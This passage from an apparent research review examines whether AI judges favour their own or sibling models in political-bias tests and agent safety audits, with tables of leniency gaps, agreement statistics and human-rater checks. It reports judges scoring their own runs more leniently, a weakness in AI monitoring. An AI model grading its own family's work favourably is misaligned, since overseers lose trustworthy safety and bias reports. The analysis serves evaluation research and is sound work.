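| GPT-5.5 | 18.8% | 21.2% | 4.0 points stricter | 6.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 43.8% | 1.5 points more lenient | 3.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5 points more lenient | −1.5 points |

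The last column subtracts each judge's general strictness from its treatment of itself. GPT-5.5's 2.5-point leniency toward itself understates how differently it treated its own runs, because it was 4.0 points stricter than the other judges with everyone else. Claude's figure isn't informative because the other judges found no misconduct in its runs that it could have excused. Li, Fung and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

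The official results exclude the scores that judges gave themselves. Including those scores would have changed the classification of 6 of 318 runs (1.9%). All six would have changed from misaligned to safe, which the researchers take as confirmation of self-preference.

However, the scoring rule produces most of that pattern. A single vote can change the classification only when the four judges split two against two. The median is then the average of the two middle scores, so middle scores of 0 and 3 give 1.5, which counts as safe. Removing a lenient self-judge from such a split changes the verdict to misaligned. Removing a harsh self-judge usually leaves it safe, so harsh self-judges would rarely show up in the results even if they were as common as lenient ones.

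About 3.5% of all runs in the main test split evenly. If the 318 self-judged runs split at the same rate, about 11 of them did, and an impartial judge would be on the lenient side in roughly half of those. The six changes are therefore close to what chance would produce. The differences in the table are better evidence of self-preference.

The study doesn't report how judges scored other models from their own developers, but its data could show this. All four judges scored older models from their own product lines, and GPT-5.5 also scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

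### Why most of these effects look smaller

In the pairwise test by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave siblings' answers 6.7 points more support than other answers. Most of the family effects in the agent benchmarks are smaller, but percentage points exaggerate the difference because the same proportional change in odds moves a rate near 50% by more points than one near 19%. Raising support from 0.483 to 0.551 multiplies the odds of a win by about 1.31. Lowering a 19% compromise rate by the 2.4 points found in *INFUSE* multiplies the odds that an agent is judged safe by about 1.18.

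The task itself probably leaves less room for favoritism. *Sci-Rho* (2026) makes this argument about GPT-5.4 grading its own solutions to science problems. The judge only checks each step against a worked solution, a narrower task than choosing the better of two open-ended answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the same broad conclusion about GPT-5.4's solutions, although the measured weakness was 13.0 to 20.8 points under GPT-5.4 and 15.5 to 25.0 under Gemini. A clear criterion doesn't fully prevent favoritism, since GPT-5 was much more lenient with unit tests failed by a model from its own family in the checklist study by Pombal and colleagues.

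Sometimes a program limits what the judge can decide. In about half of the task pairs used by Liu and colleagues, the log of the agent's actions must also show that it held back when it should have, so a lenient judge can't pass an agent that has already sent the money. Long transcripts may also weaken the effect of familiar wording, because much of the text comes from tools, simulated users or the auditor rather than the target, though none of these studies tested this.

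The favoritism looks small partly because of the statistics used to measure it. Agreement rates and rank correlations barely change when a judge favors only a few models by a point or two. Re-scoring with other judges also measures only the leniency that the judges don't share, and Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges' errors often coincide.

### How closely political judgments resemble these tasks

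A judge can check whether an agent obeyed a malicious command or falsified a record. Two essays about healthcare policy contain no comparable event, so the verdict depends more on the judge's impression of depth, tone and willingness to argue. In that respect, political judging is closer to Petri's catch-all score than to *INFUSE*.

Subject matter that involves values doesn't necessarily produce a large effect, though. *FaithfulBench* (2026) measures whether a model's advice upholds or undermines a user's religious faith. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave its own advice an average score of 0.119, compared with 0.087 from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.477 from Gemini and 0.479 from Opus, so Opus scored a model from its own family almost the same as Gemini did. But the user's religion gives the judge a standard for judging the advice, whereas a judge of political balance has to decide for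 itself what counts as neutral.

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) is the nearest match. It asks judges whether answers show social bias. The researchers worried that GPT-5 mini might find less bias in answers from its sibling GPT-5, so they had Claude Sonnet 4 re-score all the models' answers to questions about sex. The differences between the judges' scores were small and mostly symmetric around zero, with a similar pattern for GPT-5 and the unrelated Kimi K2. This is some evidence that judges don't treat a sibling's answers differently when assessing fairness. However, the judges rated each answer separately instead of comparing matched pairs, and they may share a mistaken idea of what counts as biased.

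## Developers grading their own models for political even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of political bias in the autumn of 2025, and each used one of its own models as the judge. The scores mattered commercially. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reported that President Trump had ordered developers that do business with the government to keep their chatbots free from political bias, and that federal agencies were about to get guidance on which models they could buy. The article gave Anthropic's percentages without mentioning that a Claude model had assigned them.

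### Anthropic's scores for six models

Anthropic used 1,350 matched pairs of prompts covering 150 topics in American politics and nine kinds of task, such as arguing for a position, writing a story or telling a joke. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers by choosing among the three verdicts described earlier, of which "similarly helpful" counts as even-handed.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Setup |
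|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Lowest reasoning setting, no system prompt |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Reasoning on, xAI's system prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Reasoning off, Anthropic's system prompt |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Reasoning off, Anthropic's system prompt |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Low reasoning setting, no system prompt |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's system prompt |

Anthropic's system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before a conversation starts, tells it to treat political views even-handedly. GPT-5 had no such instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so part of Claude's lead over GPT-5 may come from this difference.

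Sonnet 4.5, the judge, rated two competitors above both Claude models and rated Opus 4.1 slightly above itself. This is evidence against strong favoritism, but it doesn't exclude a bonus of a few points for its own family. Gemini's lead over Sonnet 4.5 amounts to about 40 of the 1,350 pairs, and might have been larger without such a bonus.

The Claude models did come first on a second measure, how often an answer acknowledged the opposing side. Sonnet 4.5, which also judged this measure, found such acknowledgment in 46% of Opus 4.1's answers, 35% of its own, 34% of Grok's and 31% of Llama's. Anthropic treats a higher figure as better, although a user who asked for a persuasive essay might not want the caveats. Grok did best on the third measure, refusals, with almost none, compared with 3% for Sonnet 4.5, 5% for Opus 4.1 and 9% for Llama.

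Anthropic's idea of balance also shapes both Claude's answers and the judging. Since early 2024, the company has trained Claude models on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify them as conservative or liberal. It also wrote the judge's instructions, and the judge is a Claude model. A high score therefore shows that Claude behaves much as Anthropic intended, but people with another idea of balance might score the same answers lower.

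### How closely the judges agreed

To check the results, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 judge the six models' answers to a subsample of 250 prompts. It compared their verdicts with Sonnet 4.5's on individual pairs, then correlated the judges' overall scores for the models.

| Judge compared with Sonnet 4.5 | Same verdict on even-handedness | Cohen's kappa | Correlation, even-handedness | Correlation, opposing views | Correlation, refusals |
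|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 0.76 | above 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Anthropic concluded that the results did not depend strongly on the choice of judge. GPT-5 is the only judge from another developer. The comparison with Opus 4.1 is weak evidence about favoritism, because both judges in it come from Anthropic and may share any leniency toward Claude.

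Its 92% agreement is less impressive than it looks because most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula as CAPA, the similarity measure that Goel and colleagues used.

The six published scores average 89.5%. If GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had each passed that share of pairs at random, they would have agreed on 0.895² + 0.105² = 81% of them. Their actual agreement of 92% then gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.58, close to the 0.55 that Anthropic reports. Their agreement was therefore a little more than halfway between chance and perfect.

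Anthropic's technical description acknowledges the imbalance and recommends human agreement as a better comparison. Human raters agreed only 85% of the time in what Anthropic calls a similar test, less often than the models did. But that comparison is valid only if the human raters saw a similar mix of pairs, and Anthropic doesn't report the mix. If people had passed only 60% of the pairs they saw, chance agreement would have been 52%, and 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.69, higher than the kappa between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5.

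Even if the models are more consistent, they may not be more accurate. Two judges that both reward longer essays will agree closely, whether or not length makes an essay better. Some of the disagreement among people may also be informative. If a Democrat and a Republican disagree about which healthcare essay is more persuasive, that is relevant to whether the target treated both sides equally well.

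### How a family bonus could go unnoticed

Agreement on individual pairs can stay high even if a judge favors models from its own family. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passes an extra 3% of the pairs from each Claude model and GPT-5 correctly fails them. Two of the six target models are Claude models, so overall agreement falls by only 1 percentage point.

Agreement rates also don't measure the direction of disagreements. Suppose two judges agree on 92 of 100 pairs from one target and disagree on the other 8. If each judge passes 4 of those 8, both give the target the same score. If one judge passes 7 and the other passes 1, their scores differ by 6 points.

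The correlation between overall scores is no better at detecting a bonus. Suppose the published scores include a 3-point bonus for each Claude model, and an impartial judge would have given Opus 4.1 92% and Sonnet 4.5 91%, with the other four scores unchanged. The correlation between the impartial and published scores would still be 0.99, and the ranking would be the same. With a 5-point bonus, the correlation would be 0.98, even though Sonnet 4.5's entire lead over GPT-5 would come from favoritism.

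The high correlation with Sonnet 4.5's grades is due to Llama 4, whose score is so far below the others that it accounts for 79% of the variation among the six models. Any judge that also scores Llama 4 far below the rest will correlate highly with Sonnet 4.5, however it scores the other five.

The measured correlation with GPT-5's scores was 0.86, lower than in either example, so the two judges must have disagreed by more than a small family bonus would produce. Raising Llama's published score alone by 20 points would lower the correlation only to 0.90. Either the judges differed by more than 20 points on Llama, or their scores for other models differed too. Chance variation in a sample of 250 prompts could also have contributed.

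### The disagreement over Llama 4

In an appendix to the test, Anthropic confirms that the largest gap between the two judges was for Llama 4. Its staff examined the conflicting verdicts and found two kinds of answer pairs that Claude failed but GPT-5 sometimes passed. In the first, one answer sounded neutral but avoided the request, for example by noting only that the issue is complex and that people have different views. In the second, both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued or better organized.

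Claude's stricter reading seems closer to Anthropic's stated goal of giving both sides similar depth and evidence. But Anthropic set that goal and also examined the disputed cases, and no outside raters labeled them.

Part of the gap may come from how Anthropic counted the verdicts. It applied the 0.5 probability threshold to Sonnet 4.5 but used GPT-5's printed choice, because GPT-5's probabilities weren't available. This makes the rule for Sonnet 4.5 stricter on close calls. If a judge gives "similarly helpful" 0.45 and the other two options 0.35 and 0.20, it will usually print "similarly helpful", but the pair fails under the probability rule. For opposing views, the mismatch was so large that Anthropic lowered Claude's threshold to 0.1 in this comparison to match GPT-5's verdicts.

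Neither judge is related to Llama, so this disagreement isn't family favoritism. But a difference in strictness can look like favoritism when the targets have different numbers of failures. If GPT-5 passed half of the pairs that Claude fails, whichever model wrote the answers, its own score would rise from 89% to 94.5%. That is twice the gain of the two Claude models, whose average would rise from 94.5% to 97.25%.

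### The numbers that are missing

A crossed comparison of the two judges would start from the *judge-by-family difference*:

D = (Claude's score for Claude − GPT-5's score for Claude) − (Claude's score for GPT-5 − GPT-5's score for GPT-5).

In each bracket, the first name is the judge and the second is the target. D is zero if the judges differ by the same amount on both targets, and positive if each judge is relatively generous to its own family. But the uniformly lenient GPT-5 in the example also produces a positive D, (94.5 − 97.25) − (89 − 94.5) = 2.75 points, without any favoritism. The comparison would therefore need Gemini and Grok as unrelated targets, to show how much each judge raises models with similar scores. They would also help show which judge is responsible for a positive D, since GPT-5 was lenient toward itself and two siblings in Petri's safety audit.

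Anthropic's written results don't contain the values needed to calculate D. They include Sonnet 4.5's scores for the full set of 1,350 pairs, but not for the 250 prompts that GPT-5 also judged. GPT-5's scores for Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and itself appear only in a chart.

The sample would also be too small to detect a modest effect. If each model contributed 250 pairs and the judges disagreed on 8% of them, D would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the check could detect a difference of 10 points but not one of 3. Having GPT-5 judge all 1,350 pairs would reduce the margin to about 2 points.

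### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores each answer separately instead of comparing two. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative version claims that the country is being invaded and asks why the government doesn't send the military.

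The judge is GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

It then gives the answer an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (strong bias).

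OpenAI tested GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older two, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. All four are OpenAI models, and one of them is also the judge, so the comparison can't show whether the judge favors OpenAI's models over other developers'.

OpenAI averages the bias scores instead of subtracting one side's from the other's, so a fixed bonus from the judge doesn't cancel out, and any faults the judge misses make the target model look less biased. If an older model averages 0.10, a 30% improvement is only 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 1, so a judge that was slightly more lenient with its own generation than with older models in the same family could produce part of that improvement.

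OpenAI wrote reference responses to illustrate the standard of objectivity in the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, and used them to refine the judge's instructions until the scores seemed accurate. This tests whether the judge applies OpenAI's standard, but not whether the standard is neutral or whether the judge applies it equally to other developers' models. OpenAI doesn't report how often the judge agreed with human raters or with another company's model. Even the reference responses scored above zero, which OpenAI attributes to the judge's strict instructions.

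General leniency in the judge would have less effect on the finding that strongly charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than strongly charged conservative ones did. A judge with an off-center neutral point could still distort that difference, since it might detect slant more readily in one direction.

OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses show signs of political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that most ChatGPT conversations aren't about politics, so this figure doesn't measure how often the political answers are biased.

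### Claude judges in 2026

Anthropic has continued to use its test for new models, and reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an update on election safeguards. The test also appears in the company's system cards, which accompany each new model. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, describes the judge only as "A Claude grader". The card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, uses the same phrase, and neither card mentions an outside judge in its account of the test.

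Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about one percentage point of one another on even-handedness. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported results comparable to those of Opus 4.8 across its safeguards tests, which include tests for bias. Anthropic itself ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations.

The charts in the May and June cards compare Claude models only with other Claude models, so equal leniency toward all of them would raise every score without changing their order. The cards also don't name the judge, so readers can't tell whether a change from one card to the next comes from the target or from a stricter or more lenient judge. Anthropic does warn that earlier models' results vary between cards because of routine updates to the evaluation. A difference of one percentage point is only 13 or 14 pairs.

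The practice extends well beyond politics. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier system card, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that most of the card is "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision. He objects to the automation as much as to a model judging its own family, so replacing Claude with a GPT judge wouldn't answer his objection.

Anthropic published its prompts for others to use, and some researchers have also adopted a Claude judge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used Anthropic's 1,350 prompt pairs to test models trained on text by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge. The researchers warn that the judge may favor a related model's way of writing, so they treat their results as showing only the direction of an effect. They repeated the training and testing five times with different random seeds, which reduces chance variation but not this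 bias.

### The objection to self-grading

In *AI's Political Architecture*, published shortly after the two companies' tests, the Stanford political economist Andy Hall calls both efforts serious and thoughtful but objects to their choice of judge. He argues that a model may not detect biases it acquired in training, much as partisans rarely consider themselves biased, and that model judges often disagree with ordinary Americans about which answers are slanted. He also argues that the public won't trust a company's rating of its own product, even if the rating is accurate.

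Only part of this objection depends on the judge and the graded model coming from the same developer. If models from several developers share a political lean, as the approval ratings collected by Stray and colleagues suggest, an outside judge may miss it too. The gap between models and the public is a problem for any model judge, and Hall gives no figure for its size. The argument about trust applies most directly to self-grading, since an outside judge could make a score more credible even if the score stayed the same.

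Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters. Meta made Llama 4, which scored lowest in Anthropic's test, but his objection would apply equally to a test that favored Meta.

### What people saw in the answers

Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer instead had Americans compare models' answers to questions about contested issues, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, without knowing which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarizes 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 topics. Both Democrats and Republicans found that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

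The perceived lean varied by topic. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where Hall teaches, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived lean, especially among Republicans, so the results also depend on how researchers set up the models.

When the researchers repeated the test in late summer 2025, Gemini was again the only major model close to neutral, but Grok was now the most left-leaning. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, though Democrats also saw it in three of the five major models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than answers slanted toward either side.

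These ratings are consistent with the Anthropic judge's score for Gemini but seem to contradict its 96% even-handedness score for Grok. But Anthropic's test measures whether a model does an equally good job when users request opposite arguments, while the human raters saw how a model answers when the user hasn't taken a side. A model could write equally strong essays for and against the death penalty and still favor abolition when someone asks for its view. The tests may also have used different versions of Grok or different system prompts.

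The Grok result therefore doesn't show that Claude judged badly. Human studies don't all agree about Grok either. In the later study by Stray and colleagues, Grok's default answers came closest to equal approval from both sides. Perceived slant depends on the questions, the model version and how people are asked to respond, even when no language model does the judging.

Human ratings are useful here because people don't belong to the same model family as any of the targets. To check the Claude judge directly, people from both parties would have to rate the same pairs of answers that it judged. If they failed more of the Claude models' pairs than the judge did, but agreed with it about Gemini and Grok, that would be evidence of favoritism. The 85% agreement that Anthropic reports doesn't provide this check, because it measures how often human raters agreed with one another.

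*NewsBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle news, comes closer to this kind of check. Experts drew on standards from journalism, government and political institutions to write rules for different kinds of prompts. The rules require a model to carry out a request for a one-sided argument faithfully, correct a false premise in a loaded question without overcorrecting, and balance the sides when a question turns on values. The researchers calibrated a model judge against expert verdicts on about 300 prompts and answers, and tested it on about 160 new ones.

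Researchers could use labels like these to test whether a judge makes more favorable errors on its siblings' answers than on other models' answers. But 160 examples are too few to detect a small bias. If half came from siblings and the judge was wrong about 15% of the time, the difference between the two error rates would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The experts' labels also cover only American politics, so researchers can't use them to test how a judge treats disputes between countries.

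## Judging how models treat states and parties with outside judges

Researchers can avoid self-grading by choosing a judge whose developer has no model in the test. *Poli-Bias*, which tests how models treat countries in conflict, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to judge seven freely downloadable models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and the Chinese developer MiniMax. The judge therefore scored no models from its own developer.

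### Swapping the countries in a legal scenario

Each matched pair describes the same act twice, with the two countries' roles swapped. In one version, Russian forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. In the other, the forces are Ukrainian and the civilians Russian. Every other detail is identical, including the year. The researchers set the scenarios in 2028, which was in the future, so that none could match a real event. Depending on the prompt, the target model must classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue for the country under attack.

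The researchers combined 61 scenarios with 32 pairs of countries to produce 800 prompt pairs for each model, or 5,600 in total. For each model, 600 prompt pairs concern countries in conflict or political tension, such as China and Taiwan. The other 200 are controls, which use either countries on good terms, such as France and Germany, or invented ones, such as Valdoria and Kestran. The judge compares the two answers on wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. The five scores add up to a total between 0 (equal treatment) and 15.

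| Model | Conflict and tension | Controls | Gap, Claude as judge | Gap, GLM-4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 2.17 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 1.02 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 1.59 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

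All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. This gap is more informative than the raw score, because any two long answers differ somewhat. When the researchers changed only the opening line of a prompt, Claude still gave the two answers an average difference of 2.54 points. Swapping the countries on the same items gave 3.78, so about two thirds of the raw score is unrelated to the countries.

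The Qwen models are uneven partly because they sometimes reject the scenario. In 22.3% of conflict and tension pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries, for example by objecting that the events never happened. Excluding the pairs in which it rejected a premise lowers its score from 4.96 to 3.27. GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest score partly because it often refused both versions.

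Both Qwen models also treated countries less evenly when China was involved. They scored 1.63 and 2.43 points higher on those scenarios than on scenarios involving other countries in conflict or tension, while the difference for the other five models was at most 0.55 points.

One check needed no judge, because the prompt asked for a severity rating from 1 to 10 and a program could read the number directly from the answer. Swapping countries in conflict or tension changed the rating by 0.37 points on average, compared with 0.22 for the controls, and the change was larger than in the controls for all seven models.

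### A second judge, hidden names and human raters

The researchers had GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, score the same answers. It ranked the models almost identically to Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but gave each model a total 1.5 to 2.2 points higher. A higher score means more unequal treatment, so GLM-4.7 was the stricter judge, although the researchers call it the more lenient one. The intraclass correlation between the judges' scores on individual pairs was 0.89 ignoring this difference in strictness and 0.74 counting it as disagreement. Of 21 comparisons in the study, 19 led to the same conclusion with either judge.

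Comparing the two judges also gives a rough test of national favoritism. GLM-4.7, the Chinese judge, found an average gap 0.13 points smaller than Claude did for the three Chinese models and 0.07 points smaller for the other four. A difference of 0.06 on a 15-point scale gives no reason to think that GLM-4.7 went easier on the Chinese models. This doesn't test family favoritism, because GLM-4.7 isn't from the same family as any of them.

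To test whether the judges reacted to particular countries, the researchers replaced the names with "Country X" and "Country Y" in 1,050 pairs and removed other clues, such as capitals and leaders. Claude could identify both countries in about 10% of the conflict pairs after these changes. Its scores for real countries in conflict or tension fell by 0.25 points, compared with 0.05 for invented countries, so knowing the names added about 0.20 points. The ranking of the models did not change.

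Hiding the names had a larger effect on which country Claude considered favored. Among pairs with a clear direction, Claude judged Israel to be favored in 78% when the names were visible and 50% when they were hidden. The United States' share fell from 79% to 54%, while Ukraine's fell only from 82% to 72%. The results don't show whether Claude had prior views about these countries or made legitimate use of background knowledge that the masking removed. An outside judge may therefore be reliable about how unevenly a model treats two countries but less so about which one benefits.

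Two master's students then scored 50 pairs without seeing either judge's verdict. The table gives weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts close but unequal scores as partial agreement.

| Comparison | All 50 pairs | Randomly chosen half |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude with the people | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7 with the people | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The other half consisted of the pairs on which the two judges disagreed most. On these, Claude's agreement with the students fell to 0.24, although the students still agreed with each other at 0.67. Claude found less unequal treatment than the students did, and GLM-4.7 found more.

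The students' blind scores are better evidence than the labels the researchers used to develop the judge's instructions. Those labels came from 20 people who reviewed scores from an earlier version of the Claude judge and accepted 80.6% of them. People who see a score first tend to stay close to it, which favors the judge that produced it. Where the reviewers corrected a score, GLM-4.7 agreed with them slightly more than Claude did (0.38 compared with 0.33).

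### What changes when the judge knows the author's nationality

In the masking test, the names belonged to the countries under discussion. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) instead changed the nationality of a text's supposed author. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a Mistral model wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, such as vaccination and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model rated its agreement with every statement from 0% to 100% under ten conditions. One condition named no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, sometimes with a nationality, or to a language model.

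When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer. It fell for all four judges when the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China". DeepSeek's agreement fell most, by 6.2 points across all topics. On international politics it fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

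DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, reacted most strongly, and it reacted against Chinese authors. The American Grok 2 was closer to DeepSeek than to the American o3-mini, so the results don't divide neatly into Chinese and Western models. One model also can't represent all Chinese developers.

Germani and Spitale attribute the effect to expectations about what people from a country believe, rather than hostility toward them. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwanese independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", because it associated Chinese authors with support for the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favor of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was "a person from the USA" instead of "a person". On the war in Gaza, where the statements apparently didn't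 conflict with the views DeepSeek associated with Chinese authors, its agreement rose by 1.2 points when the author was described as Chinese.

Three of the four models also agreed less with a statement when told they had written it themselves, whereas the judges in the experiment by Chae and colleagues gave higher scores to work labeled as their own. The tasks differ, since one measured agreement with political claims and the other measured the quality of story ideas. In one case, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement by Grok 2 in favor of Taiwanese independence at 50% without a label and at 0% when told that DeepSeek had written it, objecting that the statement contradicted the One-China policy. A judge that knows which developer built the target might likewise compare the target's answers with the position it expects from that developer, which would make it stricter with a sibling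 model rather than more lenient.

The ratings without labels also show why self-preference is hard to measure in political text. A judge may prefer its own answers because it holds the position they express. On Taiwan, DeepSeek agreed 91.7% with its own statements and 56.3% with Grok 2's. At least some of Grok 2's statements supported independence, which DeepSeek disputed, so the 35-point gap may reflect political disagreement as well as any self-preference.

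Without labels, the four models accepted most of one another's statements. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* reports Spitale's conclusion from this agreement that "There is no LLM war of ideologies". That goes further than the data, because a judge that approves of any reasonable-sounding paragraph would also accept most of the statements. Even if the four models do share a political outlook, their agreement doesn't show that the outlook is neutral.

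### Three rivals and one balanced answer

PoliticsBench, a role-play test by Khetan and Khetan, shows how rival judges can agree on a questionable neutral point. The test puts eight models through 20 political conflicts, such as a union drive at work, and increases the pressure to take a side over four stages. Judges score each answer on ten traits, half liberal and half conservative, and the researchers combine the scores into a scale from −100 (entirely right-leaning) to +100 (entirely left-leaning).

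The study used three judges that had leaned in different directions in its first experiments. Grok 4.1 was furthest to the right, GPT-4.1 mini furthest to the left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the middle. The judges still agreed closely, with a weighted kappa between 0.84 and 0.91.

The judges then scored three control answers. A clearly left-leaning answer averaged 50.1 and a clearly right-leaning one −62.3. A deliberately balanced answer, which should have scored zero, averaged 15.5, and all the judges placed it to the left. Their scores for the balanced answer had a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with 7.8 and 10.6 for the other two.

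Kappa can't detect such an error because it compares the judges only with one another. Suppose an answer deserves a 25 and three judges score it 38, 40 and 42. The scores are within 4 points of one another but about 15 points too high. If all three judges made the same error on every answer, they would agree exactly as well as if they made none.

The results depend on which score counts as the center. Grok's average of −7.8 is not significantly different from zero, so it looks roughly centrist in the published result. If the true center is 15.5, Grok is 23 points to the right of it, more than three standard errors away, and Claude, with an average of 24.8, is only 9 points to the left. Subtracting 15.5 assumes that the control answer was balanced, which nobody outside the project confirmed. It also assumes that the error is the same along the whole scale, although the judges placed the balanced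 answer 35 points from the left-leaning control and 78 points from the right-leaning one.

The scoring rules may cause part of the error. The ten traits form opposing pairs, and the last pair contrasts moral certainty with nuanced pragmatism. If nuanced pragmatism counts as the liberal trait, as the order of the list implies, an answer that weighs both sides gets a left-leaning score. Any judge that followed the rules would then make the same mistake, so switching to a rival's model wouldn't help.

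When tested as targets, the GPT and Grok models were 37 points apart, but judges from the same two developers placed the balanced answer in almost the same position. This suggests that a model's own lean does not reliably predict where it places the center when it judges others. The evidence is limited to a single balanced answer, but it weakens the case for expecting a judge from the target's developer to share the target's neutral point more closely than a judge from another developer would.

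In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) have a judge score how evasive or slanted each model's answer is, then subtract the median score of the other models from the target's score. This avoids having to choose a neutral point. The version of DeepSeek-R1 on the developer's website stood out on questions about China, but the version on Amazon's servers did not. Neither stood out on sensitive questions about the United States. Meta's chatbot likewise stood out on questions about Meta, while the freely downloadable Llama 4 did not.

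This method measures how much a model differs from the others in the comparison, so it can't show whether the model is neutral. If all the models lean left by 10 points, each scores zero. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that most of their comparison models are Western and that adding Eastern ones could change the DeepSeek result. They also excluded OpenAI's and Google's models because their judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, came from those developers. The exclusion keeps same-family favoritism from affecting the scores but also makes it impossible to measure.

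### Named politicians in two encyclopedias

The Grokipedia audit by Vlahos and colleagues concerns named members of government. The researchers chose the four judges for variety: Grok, which had written one of the encyclopedias; Claude, which Anthropic had trained to be politically even-handed; DeepSeek, which came from outside the West; and Mistral, which was European. They took each politician's ideology from expert ratings of political parties, so no language model decided who counted as right-wing or socially liberal.

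The judges found bias in 39% of their ratings of Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of their ratings of Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia favored politicians from economically right-wing parties, with ratings 0.22 points more favorable, on a scale from −2 to +2, for each standard deviation a party was further to the right. Wikipedia was 0.08 points more favorable to politicians whose parties support LGBT equality, while Grokipedia was 0.10 points less favorable to them. Ideology accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings of Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia.

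The share of articles that each judge called neutral offers another way to look for favoritism by Grok.

| Judge | Grokipedia, neutral | Wikipedia, neutral | Difference | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 points | 2.97 |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 points | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 points | 1.64 |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 points | 1.23 |

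The last column divides the odds that a judge calls a Wikipedia article neutral by the odds for a Grokipedia article. By that measure, Grok distinguished between the encyclopedias much less than the other three judges did, which is consistent with mild favoritism toward its own text. The ratio corrects for DeepSeek's habit of calling nearly everything neutral, which left little room for a difference in percentage points. On that scale, Grok's difference is barely smaller than DeepSeek's.

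Grok's judgments of individual articles weren't unusual, however. Its weighted kappa with each of the other three judges was between 0.52 and 0.62, whereas Claude's was 0.36 with DeepSeek and 0.39 with Mistral. A check for outlier judges would have flagged Claude before Grok, even though Grok was the one judging its own writing.

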